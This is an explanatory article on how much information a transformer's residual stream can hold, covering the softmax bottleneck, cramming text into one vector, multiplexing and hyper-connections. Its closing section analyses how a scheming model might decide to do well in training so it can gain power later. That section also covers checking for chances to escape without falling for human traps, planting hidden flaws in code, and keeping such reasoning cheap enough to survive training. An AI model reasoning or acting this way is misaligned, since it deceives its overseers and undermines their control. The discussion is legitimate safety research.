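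The match with the toy networks is suggestive, but it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the measurements cover only the unembedding and don't show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The wider models are also deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers also contributes to the loss, and suggest that this contribution may shrink with width at a similar rate. Experiments that widen only the stream test the cause more directly.

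### The limit at the output

The unembedding matrix W turns the d numbers in the final stream vector into scores for a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or 130,000 tokens. If H is a matrix with one such vector per row, the scores for all contexts are:

scores = HWᵀ

This product has rank at most d, so the scores for all possible contexts lie in a d-dimensional subspace. If the true next-token probabilities require more dimensions, the model can't match them all exactly, however good its layers are. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

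In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several trained models and fitted new unembedding matrices of limited rank to their final activations. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. Godey and colleagues also built tables of next-token probabilities from the preceding four tokens. Approximating these tables at rank 1,000 to 2,000 could halve the error, but the error became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000.

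This may explain why the loss of small Pythia models, those with up to 410 million parameters, rose near the end of training. In Pythia 160M, accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the final one. The singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices had become nearly equal, but at about the same time, one in each matrix suddenly began to dominate the rest. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

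The rank limit itself may do little harm. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that a rank-d approximation can match the next-token frequencies for a sample of contexts much more closely than the predictions of even the largest models tested. It is unclear whether this would hold for many more contexts, since any table with at most d rows has rank d or less. A low rank can also make it impossible for some tokens to get the highest score, but Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found such tokens in only 13 of 150 models, and the tokens affected were very rare.

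*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary if only the most likely token matters. If the tokens' vectors are spaced around a circle, a stream vector pointing at one of them gives that token the highest score. Lengthening the stream vector brings the token's probability as close to 1 as desired.

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck mainly harms training. Each prediction produces an error signal with one number per token in the vocabulary, but only its projection onto d dimensions reaches the layers below. In five model families, the lost part had 95% to 99% of the signal's length, about the same as for a projection onto a random subspace. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, for example, the part lost in a random projection would have 98% of the signal's length.

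To measure the effect, they trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and a residual stream of width 4,096, limiting the rank of the unembedding to values from 32 to 4,096. Every doubling of the rank lowered the loss. The full-rank model needed a sixteenth as much text to reach the rank-32 model's final loss. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the average test score differed by 0.55 points.

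The earlier experiment, which found a threshold of about 1,000, fitted only the unembedding to finished models, while here all the layers had to learn through the bottleneck, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The eight models trained on only 11 billion tokens, so some of the gaps might shrink with longer training. The higher-rank models also had up to 11% more parameters.

In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi tested whether a network can fail to learn a task that it has the capacity to solve. They trained a model of width 576 on sequences that repeat a single token, which it could in principle predict perfectly with a vocabulary of any size. The model learned the task with a small vocabulary, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried.

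## How much can be packed into one vector in practice

A single vector at the input of Llama 3.1 8B can hold enough information for the model to reproduce 1,568 tokens of text, although nobody trained it for this. Running several computations through one stream is harder. Networks trained to do so have handled up to 40 inputs at once on some tasks, but they lose much more accuracy on others. Ordinary language models can work on several tasks at once, but only in limited ways.

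### A vector fitted to one text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put one extra vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would normally go. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only this vector, by gradient descent, until the model predicted the text correctly. Each text needed its own vector, and finding one took up to 20 minutes. The vector is the initial residual stream at its position, and information from it can reach later positions only through attention.

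A text counted as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens. Llama 3.1 8B stored 1,568 tokens from books in one vector. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so the result didn't depend on having seen the text in training. It also stored 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Pythia 160M stored only 80 tokens from books.

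The limit depends on how hard the text is to predict. A text's total cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to specify it, given the model's own predictions. The vector reduces this number, and the reduction is called the information gain:

information gain = cross-entropy without the vector − cross-entropy with the vector

For each Llama 3 model, the largest possible gain was about the same whatever the text. The model could reproduce a whole text if the text's cross-entropy was below this limit. For texts above the limit, the vector still removed about that many bits, but the model made some errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain averaged 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words. Fewer random words fit because each takes more bits to specify. The Pythia models, by contrast, gained more on random words than on books (630 bits compared with 431 for Pythia 410M).

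### Bits available and bits recovered

The vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. The 4,866 bits recovered are 7% of that, or about 1.2 bits per dimension.

Kuratov and colleagues get a higher figure by measuring utilisation in tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,256, a token carries at most 17 bits, so 65,536 bits could specify about 3,860 tokens. The vector let the model predict 1,094 more tokens correctly than it could alone, which is 28% of that maximum. But the vector supplied only about 4.4 bits for each of these tokens, because the model could partly guess them without it, so the 7% figure better measures how much information the vector held.

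Not all of the other 93% is usable. The last few bits of a 16-bit number probably make too little difference for the later layers to detect. Many different vectors also encode the same text, which leaves fewer vectors to encode anything else. Repeating the search for the same text from different starting points often produced vectors no more alike than vectors for different texts.

The limit depends on more than width. Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B both have a width of 2,048, but the gain on books was 793 bits for Pythia and 2,120 for Llama. The layers of Llama, the newer model, are evidently much better at extracting information from the vector. Using more vectors raised the total almost in proportion. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

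These experiments test how much information one vector can store. At each position, the model needs to extract only enough of it to predict the next token, so it never has to use all 4,866 bits at once.

### Perfect reproduction and what it costs

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that a vector can meet the 99% standard and still fail to reproduce its text when the model generates freely. The few errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and a wrong start leads to errors in the rest of the text. With 1,568 tokens in the vector, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.96% of the tokens right when it was given the correct text so far, but only 40% on average when it continued from its own output.

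Their method starts with a vector for the first token and adds one token at a time, adjusting the vector until the model reproduces the whole passage perfectly. It stops when it can't do this within a fixed number of steps. Under this stricter test, Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, only slightly fewer than in the original result, and this time free generation was also perfect.

Restricting the vector to a 256-dimensional subspace, fitted separately to each text, raised the average to 1,697 tokens. In SmolLM2 1.7B, it rose from 335 to 957. Every vector in the subspace was also available without the restriction, so the lower figures must partly reflect a failure to find better vectors, and the true limits could be higher still. However, when the team fitted one subspace to 50 texts and reused it for 50 others, SmolLM2's capacity fell to about 9 tokens, so the result doesn't mean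 that 256 dimensions are enough for any text.

To find out what sets the limit, Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, fine-tuned them briefly and repeated the test. The table shows how many tokens the models reproduced perfectly, on average.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
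| SmolLM3 3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3 8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

They conclude that capacity rises with both depth and width, because width stores the text and depth unpacks it. The evidence for depth is good. The one exception is the full SmolLM2, but it stored 957 tokens with the restricted search, which suggests that its result of 335 is too low. The evidence for width is weaker, since the models also differ in parameter count and training. SmolLM2, the smallest, stores more than both Qwen3 models at two and four layers, and Llama 3.1 8B stores almost twice as much as Qwen3 8B.

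A vector packed with text also makes the model worse at other tasks. Placing one before the text it encoded, with the text left in place, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag from 61.9% to 40.8%. HellaSwag asks the model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, where the model had to write out its answer, accuracy fell to near zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

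Blocking the other tokens from attending to the vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the stored text. Attention to the vector is highest in the late layers, yet blocking it there changed little. The early computations that unpack the text therefore seem to be what disrupts normal processing.

Tarasov and colleagues describe cramming as brittle steering of the model rather than a dense encoding of meaning. That fairly describes how the model can use the vector, but the vector must still contain the information, since the model has no other way of knowing which random words come next. The damage also doesn't show that the stream ran out of capacity, because the question's tokens have their own residual streams, which the vector disturbs through attention.

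### Several inputs in one pass

Multiplexing is a stronger test, because the network has to carry out its whole computation on several unrelated inputs at once. It works in four steps:

1. Transform each input with a fixed operation of its own, a step called binding.
2. Add the results to get one vector of the usual width at each position.
3. Run the network once on the sum.
4. Separate the output into one result per input.

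A simple way to bind an input is to multiply its coordinates by a fixed list of random signs, each +1 or −1. For inputs x₁ and x₂ with sign lists a₁ and a₂, the combined vector is:

s = a₁ ⊙ x₁ + a₂ ⊙ x₂

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Applying the same signs twice cancels them, so multiplying s by a₁ recovers the first input plus noise:

a₁ ⊙ s = x₁ + a₁ ⊙ a₂ ⊙ x₂

The last term is as long as x₂ but points in an effectively random direction, so it interferes little with any one feature of x₁, as in the formula for packed features. This only explains how the inputs can be stored together. The network also has to keep them separate while its nonlinear layers process them, and it usually needs training to do that.

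In *DataMUX*, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) transformed each input with its own fixed linear map, combined the results, and trained the whole network to process the mixture. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by less than 2 points with 20 inputs and less than 4 with 40. The network was therefore computing on many inputs in a shared stream, but training time grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

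Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, object that none of these tasks needs attention. An attention weight is a single number for each pair of positions, computed from a query q and a key k. If both contain two inputs, the result is:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁ · k₁ + q₂ · k₂ + cross terms

Binding keeps the cross terms small, but the first two terms still merge into one weight that applies to both inputs, so each input gets a mixture of the two attention patterns. On associative recall, where a model must look up an item it saw earlier, DataMUX reached only 20% accuracy with two inputs, while an ordinary transformer with one input reached 98%.

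To avoid the blurring, Menet and colleagues used a type of attention that doesn't reduce each pair of positions to one number before combining the values. With two inputs, the model reached 97% on associative recall. On the five tasks of Long Range Arena, a test with long inputs, the average score fell by 1.07 points with two inputs and 3.43 with four.

Those small losses apply only when the attention step alone processes the inputs together. When the MLP layer also processed them together, the losses rose to 3.8 and 13.1 points. Even then, the network separated the inputs again before the next layer, so each had its own vector between layers. The experiment therefore shows that inputs can share computation within a layer, but it gives little evidence about whether several computations can share one residual stream from start to finish.

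Their image network is closer to that case, because it keeps the images combined through nearly all its layers. On CIFAR100, which has 100 kinds of object, its accuracy was 83.2% with one image, 82.3% with two and 78.4% with four. *ConcatPlexer* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger loss after adapting DataMUX to ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds. The adapted transformer reached 54% with two images and 48% with four, compared with 77.9% for a standard one. It also split images into tokens differently, so combining images may not account for the whole gap.

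All these networks were trained to multiplex. In *RevMUX*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead froze a language model and trained only small adapters around part of it. The first few layers process each input separately. With two inputs, an adapter then compresses each to half the width, mixes the compressed inputs reversibly, and places the results side by side. After the remaining layers, another adapter undoes the mixing. The table shows average accuracy on four language tasks.

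| Model | One input | Two inputs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.2% | 81.2% | −2.0 |
| T5 Small | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
| T5 Base | 89.3% | 82.5% | −6.9 |
| T5 Large | 91.9% | 82.6% | −9.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.2% | 86.4% | +8.2 |

The gain for Llama 3 8B doesn't mean that sharing helps, because the adapters were trained on the tasks, while the model with one input had only a written prompt. A fair comparison would need adapters trained for a single input.

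Xu and colleagues note that larger T5 models lose more accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if lack of width were the problem. T5 Base and T5 Large end up with almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the limit lies in the adapters or in how well the frozen layers handle the unfamiliar mixture. But training BERT along with its adapters raised its average only to 81.8%, so freezing can't explain most of BERT's loss.

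### Several tasks on one input

Language models can also compute several answers to the same question without being trained to. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama 3 70B a prompt with 80 solved additions in random order, followed by 91 + 83 for the model to solve. A quarter of the solved additions had answers in digits, and the rest had answers in English, French or Spanish words. The model assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, leaving about 2% for everything else.

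This ability doesn't depend on training with mixed prompts. The team trained a small GPT-2 model to copy one character from a string of eight, and all the examples within each training prompt used the same position. When they gave the model prompts with equal numbers of examples for two positions, it assigned each of the two answers a probability of about one half.

Task vectors are internal activations that encode which task the examples in a prompt call for. In Llama 3 8B, the vector for a prompt that mixed tasks lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the number of examples of each. Inserting an average of two task vectors into the model made it assign probability to both tasks' answers, but also raised the probability of irrelevant ones. Specifying a mixture of tasks therefore takes few extra dimensions.

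Xiong and colleagues also prove by construction that a transformer can do this. A network with seven layers, K heads per layer and a width of order d + log(mn) is enough for K tasks, where d is the dimension of the vectors the tasks act on, m is the number of examples in the prompt and n is the length of each example. The heads apply every task to every example in parallel. The network compares each result with the example's answer, marks the tasks that match and averages these marks over the examples. It then uses the averages to weight each task's answer to the final question.

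The stated width doesn't grow with the number of tasks K, but the outline of the proof stores a separate error for each task, so the width would presumably have to grow once K is large compared with d. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find this solution.

Given examples of six operations on a number, such as doubling and squaring it, larger Qwen 1.5 models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs than smaller ones did.

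This involves computation, but not much, because all the tasks start from the same input and some share most of the work. For example, a model can add 91 and 83 once and then express the sum in several languages. The experiments also can't show whether the tasks compete for space in the stream, because the answers' probabilities must add up to at most 1 and would fall even if each computation were perfect. After the first token of an answer, the model usually continues with only one task, which the team calls generation collapse.

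### Several candidate solutions in one vector

Some models reason by feeding a vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. In principle, such a vector can represent several possible solutions at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) tested this with a transformer trained to find a path through a network of nodes. After i steps, the vector was most similar to the vectors for nodes within i steps of the start, especially those the search had just reached, so the model was following several branches in one vector. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces this behaviour in a simplified two-layer transformer.

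Pretrained models seem not to use this option. In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to reason with such vectors on a similar task, and it answered 99% of the questions correctly. It did just as well when they removed the vectors, so it must have found the answer without a step-by-step search. When they removed the vectors from a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. In models trained from scratch, widening the stream improved accuracy much more than adding layers did.

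Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training, in which the next input is an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, this average produced almost the same internal states as the most likely token alone. They conclude that pretrained models collapse the mixture to a single token. But the entropy of the weights averaged only 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. Since the input was usually close to a single token already, the test provides little evidence about how many candidates the stream could hold.

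### Information that is no longer needed

The residual stream can also fill up with information that is no longer useful. In a 2026 experiment, a toy transformer learned to predict sequences from a random process with a hidden state. A simulated coin affected this state for a while and then stopped mattering, but its value remained readable in the residual stream long afterwards. Deleting the value then did not make predictions less accurate, but deleting it while the coin still mattered sharply increased the loss.

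When there was only one obsolete coin, narrowing the residual stream didn't make the model drop the information about it. When there were many coins in succession, the narrower models lost information about some of them, starting with the oldest. Training rewarded only prediction, so the models had no direct incentive to keep this information. It apparently stays until the model needs the space for other information.

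The experiment has two limits. First, attention can reread the coin's effects from earlier tokens, so the stream at one position isn't the model's only memory. Second, all the competing coins were obsolete, so it isn't clear that a model short of space would discard useless information first. Still, some of what researchers can read from a wide stream may be there only because nothing has displaced it.

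## Whether models improve when the residual stream is widened

Since 2024, several groups have widened the residual stream without enlarging the layers, and their models improved. Models with a stream four times as wide typically end training with a loss about 0.02 to 0.04 lower, and one design with a stream 16 times as wide matches an ordinary model while using a third less compute. If the ordinary stream had plenty of spare room, widening it should bring almost no benefit. But these designs also give later layers more control over which earlier results they read, which may account for much of the gain.

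A fair test of whether widening the residual stream improves a model needs an architecture in which the stream can grow while the layers stay the same size. In ordinary models, a wider stream also means larger layers, so comparing models of different widths can't isolate the stream's effect. Mak and Flanigan calculate that doubling the stream of a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and raises its compute by about 94%.

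### Several streams around unchanged layers

Zhu and colleagues introduced such an architecture in 2024, under the name hyper-connections. For each token, the model keeps n parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as a layer's input. In a model of width 4,096, a token's state grows from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers, while every attention and MLP layer still takes in and puts out 4,096. All the streams start as copies of the token's embedding. Three small maps connect them to each layer:

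- The read map has one weight per stream, and the layer's input is the weighted sum of the streams.
- The write map also has one weight per stream. The layer adds its output to every stream, scaled by that stream's weight.
- The mixing map is an n × n matrix that recombines the streams before the layer adds its output.

If X is the matrix with one stream per row, r the read weights, w the write weights, M the mixing matrix and f the layer, the update is:

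new X = MX + w f(rX)

The model recalculates the weights for each token from the current state. With four streams, each layer has only 24 of these weights, so they add little compute.

Adding streams is of no use without these maps. The streams start out identical. If all read weights are 1/4, all write weights are 1 and there is no mixing, they also receive identical additions, so they stay identical and the model computes exactly what an ordinary transformer would. The extra width becomes useful only when layers write to the streams or mix them in different proportions. This design therefore adds width and selective access at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the results.

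### Keeping the streams stable

An early layer's output passes through the mixing matrices of all later layers, and the product of these matrices can grow without limit. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, this product could amplify a signal by a factor of nearly 3,000, and that the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) limit this amplification by restricting the mixing matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold over any number of layers. The model produces each matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The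 result only approximately meets the constraint, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

The 27-billion-parameter model's final loss was 0.021 lower with four streams than with one, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 53.8%, but training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues work, has since used mHC in its 284-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### From four streams to sixteen

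*xHC* (2026) extends the method to 16 streams. The main experiment used a model with 18 billion parameters, of which 1.7 billion are active for each token. The training loss was 1.799 with an ordinary stream, 1.776 with mHC and four streams, and 1.758 with xHC. The average scores on 12 tests were 40.6, 44.8 and 48.8, respectively. According to curves fitted to a series of models, the ordinary architecture needs 1.50 times as much compute as xHC to reach the same loss, and mHC needs 1.19 times as much.

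Simply adding streams to mHC achieved much less. In a 10-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.029 with one stream, 2.004 with four and 1.998 with 16. In a smaller model, going from four to 16 streams also lowered the loss by only 0.006 and raised the training compute by 32%.

The xHC paper attributes this to what it calls an information bottleneck. Each layer produces a single output vector, and every stream receives a multiple of it. The streams can therefore differ only in how they weight the same outputs, and with 16 streams many of these combinations become nearly redundant. In xHC, each MLP layer writes three more vectors, each combining the layer's outputs at the current token and a few preceding ones. This lowered the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model with 16 streams from 1.998 to 1.984. A second change, updating only four of the 16 streams at each layer, left the loss almost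 unchanged at 1.983 and cut the additional compute from 20.1% to 3.3%.

The three extra vectors bring in information from other tokens, so they might also improve a model with an ordinary stream. Part of xHC's advantage could therefore be unrelated to the size of the stream. But the vectors helped more when there were more streams, as the bottleneck explanation predicts.

The gains should shrink even without a bottleneck. If the loss from interference is proportional to 1/d, as the simplest theory suggests, going from one stream to four removes 75% of it, and going from four to 16 removes another 19%. The first step should then gain four times as much as the second, which roughly matches the 10-billion-parameter model's gains of 0.025 and 0.006. *Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, reports a similar pattern. Making the stream two, four and eight times as wide lowered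 the loss by 0.020, 0.028 and 0.035. The 1/d rule, fitted to the first figure, gives 0.030 and 0.035 for the others. These are few data points, and the ByteDance team also widened the token embeddings, but the results show that small gains from additional streams don't prove that the streams are redundant.

In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the bottleneck more directly. They split each layer into eight groups of attention heads or neurons and gave each group its own read and write weights, keeping the layer's total size the same. In a model with 430 million parameters, going from four streams to eight lowered the loss by 0.0028 with the usual maps and by 0.0195 with the grouped ones. The 1/d rule would predict drops of about 0.006 and 0.009, respectively. How much a model gains from more streams therefore depends heavily on how its layers can read and write them.

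### A matrix in place of a vector

Mak and Flanigan's Residual Matrix Transformer enlarges the stream in another way. The state of each token is a matrix, and layers store vectors in it under learned keys. To store a vector x under the key w, a layer adds the matrix whose entries are the products wᵢxⱼ. To read with a key r, it takes the sum of the matrix's rows, weighted by the entries of r. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the result is:

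retrieved vector = Σ (r · wₚ) xₚ, where p runs over all the stored vectors

A stored vector is retrieved without interference if r matches its key and is orthogonal to all the other keys. Keys with more dimensions reduce interference because more of them can be nearly orthogonal to each other.

In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, a stream of 768 numbers becomes a 12 × 64 matrix. The layers write 288 64-number vectors into it, under keys with only 12 entries. Lengthening the keys to 64 entries enlarges the stream to 4,096 numbers but adds hardly any parameters, because the keys are short vectors.

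In the largest comparison, the matrix model's residual stream was four times as large as that of an ordinary transformer with 405 million parameters. The matrix model reached the same loss with 25% fewer parameters, 41% fewer training tokens and 58% less compute, but training took 4% longer because each step was much slower. Not all of these reductions come from the larger stream. For example, the model has fewer parameters because its attention heads read and write using short keys instead of the usual large matrices.

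In a second experiment, Mak and Flanigan trained six matrix models with residual streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers. The loss fell with every increase in the stream's size, although the smallest and largest models differed by less than 1% in parameter count and compute. The model with 4,096 numbers needed 25% fewer tokens than the one with 768 to reach the same loss. At 768, the matrix model's loss was 3.42 and the ordinary transformer's was 3.43, so the matrix design by itself made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that a stream of GPT-2 small's size has too few dimensions, although it comes from small models.

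### How trained models use the extra streams

Three studies from 2026 show that models with hyper-connections often don't make full use of all their streams. If room in the residual stream were scarce, one would expect these models to use every stream fully.

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small language models with four streams and a cheaper version of mHC. The models behaved almost as if they had a single stream. One stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. From layer 4 on, it also held most of the features the team could identify. After the first few layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged. Fixing most of them to the identity during training hardly changed perplexity on held-out text, which went from 26.22 to 25.93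 in the medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one.

The collapse may be a failure of training rather than a sign that one stream is enough. All the streams start out identical, so nothing gives them different roles. If one receives slightly more, its values grow, it contributes more to what later layers read, and training reinforces the difference. Alimaskina and colleagues therefore multiplied each initial copy by its own learned factors, which started out close to uniform. The streams became more balanced, and perplexity fell in all four models they tried, in one case from 24.61 to 22.78. Since using the streams more evenly helped, the additional ones probably had something useful to hold.

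In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no single stream dominates the whole network. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the participation ratio to the read and write weights and found that a typical layer reads from about 2.0 of the four streams and writes to about 1.8. In the first half of the network, most layers read mainly from two of the streams, and in the second half mainly from the other two. After the first layer, the streams had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, so they aren't copies of one another.

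The team then modified the trained model without retraining it. Keeping only the three largest read or write weights for each token raised perplexity by at most 2.7%, but keeping only two raised it by 12% to 14%. The model therefore relies mostly on two streams per layer but needs more than two. Replacing the mixing matrices with the identity in the first half of the network raised perplexity by 41%, while replacing them in the second half raised it by only 1.9%.

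A model trained without mixing between streams can do about as well as one trained with it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained models with 15 billion parameters and got a loss of 1.678 with one stream, 1.659 with mHC and 1.660 with four streams that never mix. Xie and colleagues found that mixing alone brought 0.022 of a total gain of 0.027, but they added the mixing matrix before the learned read and write weights. The order matters because Zhang and colleagues found that either learned read and write weights or unrestricted mixing is enough to match mHC, so whichever is added first brings most of the gain.

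Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026) zeroed pairs of the four streams in a 781-million-parameter mHC model, measured the change in its predictions by KL divergence, and then restored one stream from each pair. With streams 1 and 3 zeroed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, so the model relies on them unequally. For streams 0 and 2, the figures were 81% and 75%, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the two are redundant.

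The evidence for redundancy is weaker than it looks. In all six pairs, the figures for the two streams add up to between 138% and 155%, so the pair of streams 0 and 2 doesn't stand out much. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so halving the disturbance would undo about three quarters of the damage even if the two streams held different information.

### Room, access and optimisation

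Hyper-connections could help for reasons other than room. They turn the plain sum that a layer normally receives into a weighted one, as Li and colleagues write out:

input to layer l = Σ αₗᵢ oᵢ, where i runs over the earlier layers and the embedding

Without mixing between streams, the weight αₗᵢ is the dot product of layer l's read weights and layer i's write weights. If layer 3 writes to one stream and layer 4 to another, layer 20 can read layer 3's output without layer 4's. In an ordinary transformer, layer 20 always receives both outputs and has to separate them by direction.

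This kind of access could help even in a stream with many free dimensions, for instance because later results no longer obscure early ones. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that some streams keep useful early information, which later layers retrieve, while other streams change. *Virtual Width Networks* likewise describes the enlarged stream as a memory of earlier layers. A stream eight times as wide could hold the results of eight layers in full, or of 64 layers if each result were reduced to an eighth of its original width.

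Li and colleagues' 430-million-parameter models can be used to roughly separate the effect of storage from that of access. One design they compare, attention residuals, stores the outputs of all earlier layers separately and gives each layer its own weighted average of them.

| Design | Vectors stored per token | Mixtures read by each layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1 | 1 | 2.0713 |
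| Hyper-connections | 4 | 1 | 2.0351 |
| Hyper-connections | 8 | 1 | 2.0323 |
| Attention residuals | up to 48 | 1 | 2.0322 |
| Grouped hyper-connections | 4 | 8 | 2.0161 |
| Grouped hyper-connections | 8 | 8 | 1.9966 |

When each layer reads a single mixture of the stored vectors, storing 48 vectors is no better than storing eight and barely better than storing four. Letting each layer read and write in eight groups lowers the loss more, without widening the stream. With four streams, the grouped design's loss is 0.019 lower, of which about 0.016 comes from the grouping and 0.003 from a better formula for the weights. Better access alone can therefore lower the loss nearly as much as mHC does in much larger models. With grouped access, doubling the number of streams lowered the loss by another 0.0195, so more storage helps when the layers can use it.

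A layer that ignores a stream avoids interference from everything in it. A wider stream would also reduce interference, so some of the benefit of selective reading may come from this reduction.

Additional streams might also make training easier, since gradients can take more paths through the network. If they only made training faster, the advantage should shrink as training continues. In the largest model in *Virtual Width Networks*, it grew from 0.025 early on to 0.032 after 3 trillion tokens. *xHC* also kept its advantage when trained with Muon, a quite different training algorithm from Adam. These results are evidence against a mere speed-up, but the extra paths could still lead training to a better solution for reasons unrelated to the extra room in the residual stream.

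### A comparison that would isolate room

To isolate the effect of the stream's size, an experiment would have to change only the number of dimensions and keep everything else fixed, including how well each layer can select among earlier outputs. Mak and Flanigan's six matrix models come closest, since their layers are the same and only the length of the keys differs. But longer keys also let an attention head select particular earlier outputs more precisely, so even this experiment changes both the stream's size and the layers' access to earlier outputs.

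A stricter test would train two models with four streams of width 4,096 and the same read and write maps. In the second model, every addition to the stream would first be projected onto a fixed, random 4,096-dimensional subspace of the full 16,384 dimensions. Its layers could still favour some earlier outputs over others, but outputs written to different streams would overlap, as they do in an ordinary stream. If the second model lost most of the first model's advantage over an ordinary transformer, the advantage would have come from the extra dimensions. Otherwise, better access to earlier outputs or easier training would be the likelier cause.

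## Whether a second line of reasoning would compete for room

A scheming model is one that performs well in training only to gain power later. Its extra reasoning might take up room in the residual stream that the main task needs, and training might then remove that reasoning. Researchers haven't tested this argument directly, but several teams have given language models two tasks at once. In the study with the best controls, most second tasks lowered performance only a little, and one lowered it by a third. None of these experiments can show whether the stream's width caused the drop.

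### From extra reasoning to lost performance

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of reasoning that a scheming model might need. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take power, without falling for traps that humans set. It may also work against humans in the meantime, for example by inserting hidden flaws into code, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

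To estimate how much computation the initial decision takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If the decision takes ten steps and the model starts on the task only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. Those ten steps fill one layer, which would be about 3% of a model with 32 layers. Scheming might also save some parameters, because many simple goals could motivate it, but Carlsmith puts the saving at no more than a millionth of the model's total. He tentatively concludes that the extra reasoning uses more resources than a simpler goal saves.

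This estimate concerns time, not width. Carlsmith notes that it may not hold if the model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, and transformers do a lot in parallel. The reasoning would then need no layers of its own, but its intermediate results would have to share vectors with those of the task. The argument about room can therefore be put as four premises:

1. The extra reasoning needs active features in the stream while the model works on ordinary tasks.
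2. These features add interference when later layers read the task's features.
3. The interference raises the training loss.
4. Training removes whatever raises the loss.

If all four hold, scheming should be less likely in a model whose stream is nearly full.

### How often the reasoning has to run

Carlsmith suggests that a scheming model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and act on it without repeating the reasoning at every token. The stored conclusion takes up parameters, but it needs no room in the stream until something activates it. Training might even keep the conclusion and remove the goals that led to it, which would leave a model that no longer schemes.

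Checking for opportunities is harder to store because the answer depends on the situation, but it could be rare. Most training texts contain nothing that looks like an opportunity, so a single feature that detects promising situations could keep the rest of the reasoning inactive most of the time. The model could also check at tokens where the next word is obvious, and later tokens would only have to fetch the result through attention.

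If a second line of reasoning ran on one token in 1,000 and raised the loss on those tokens by 0.1, the average loss would rise by 0.0001. That is about 1/200 of the reduction in loss that models typically get from a stream four times as wide.

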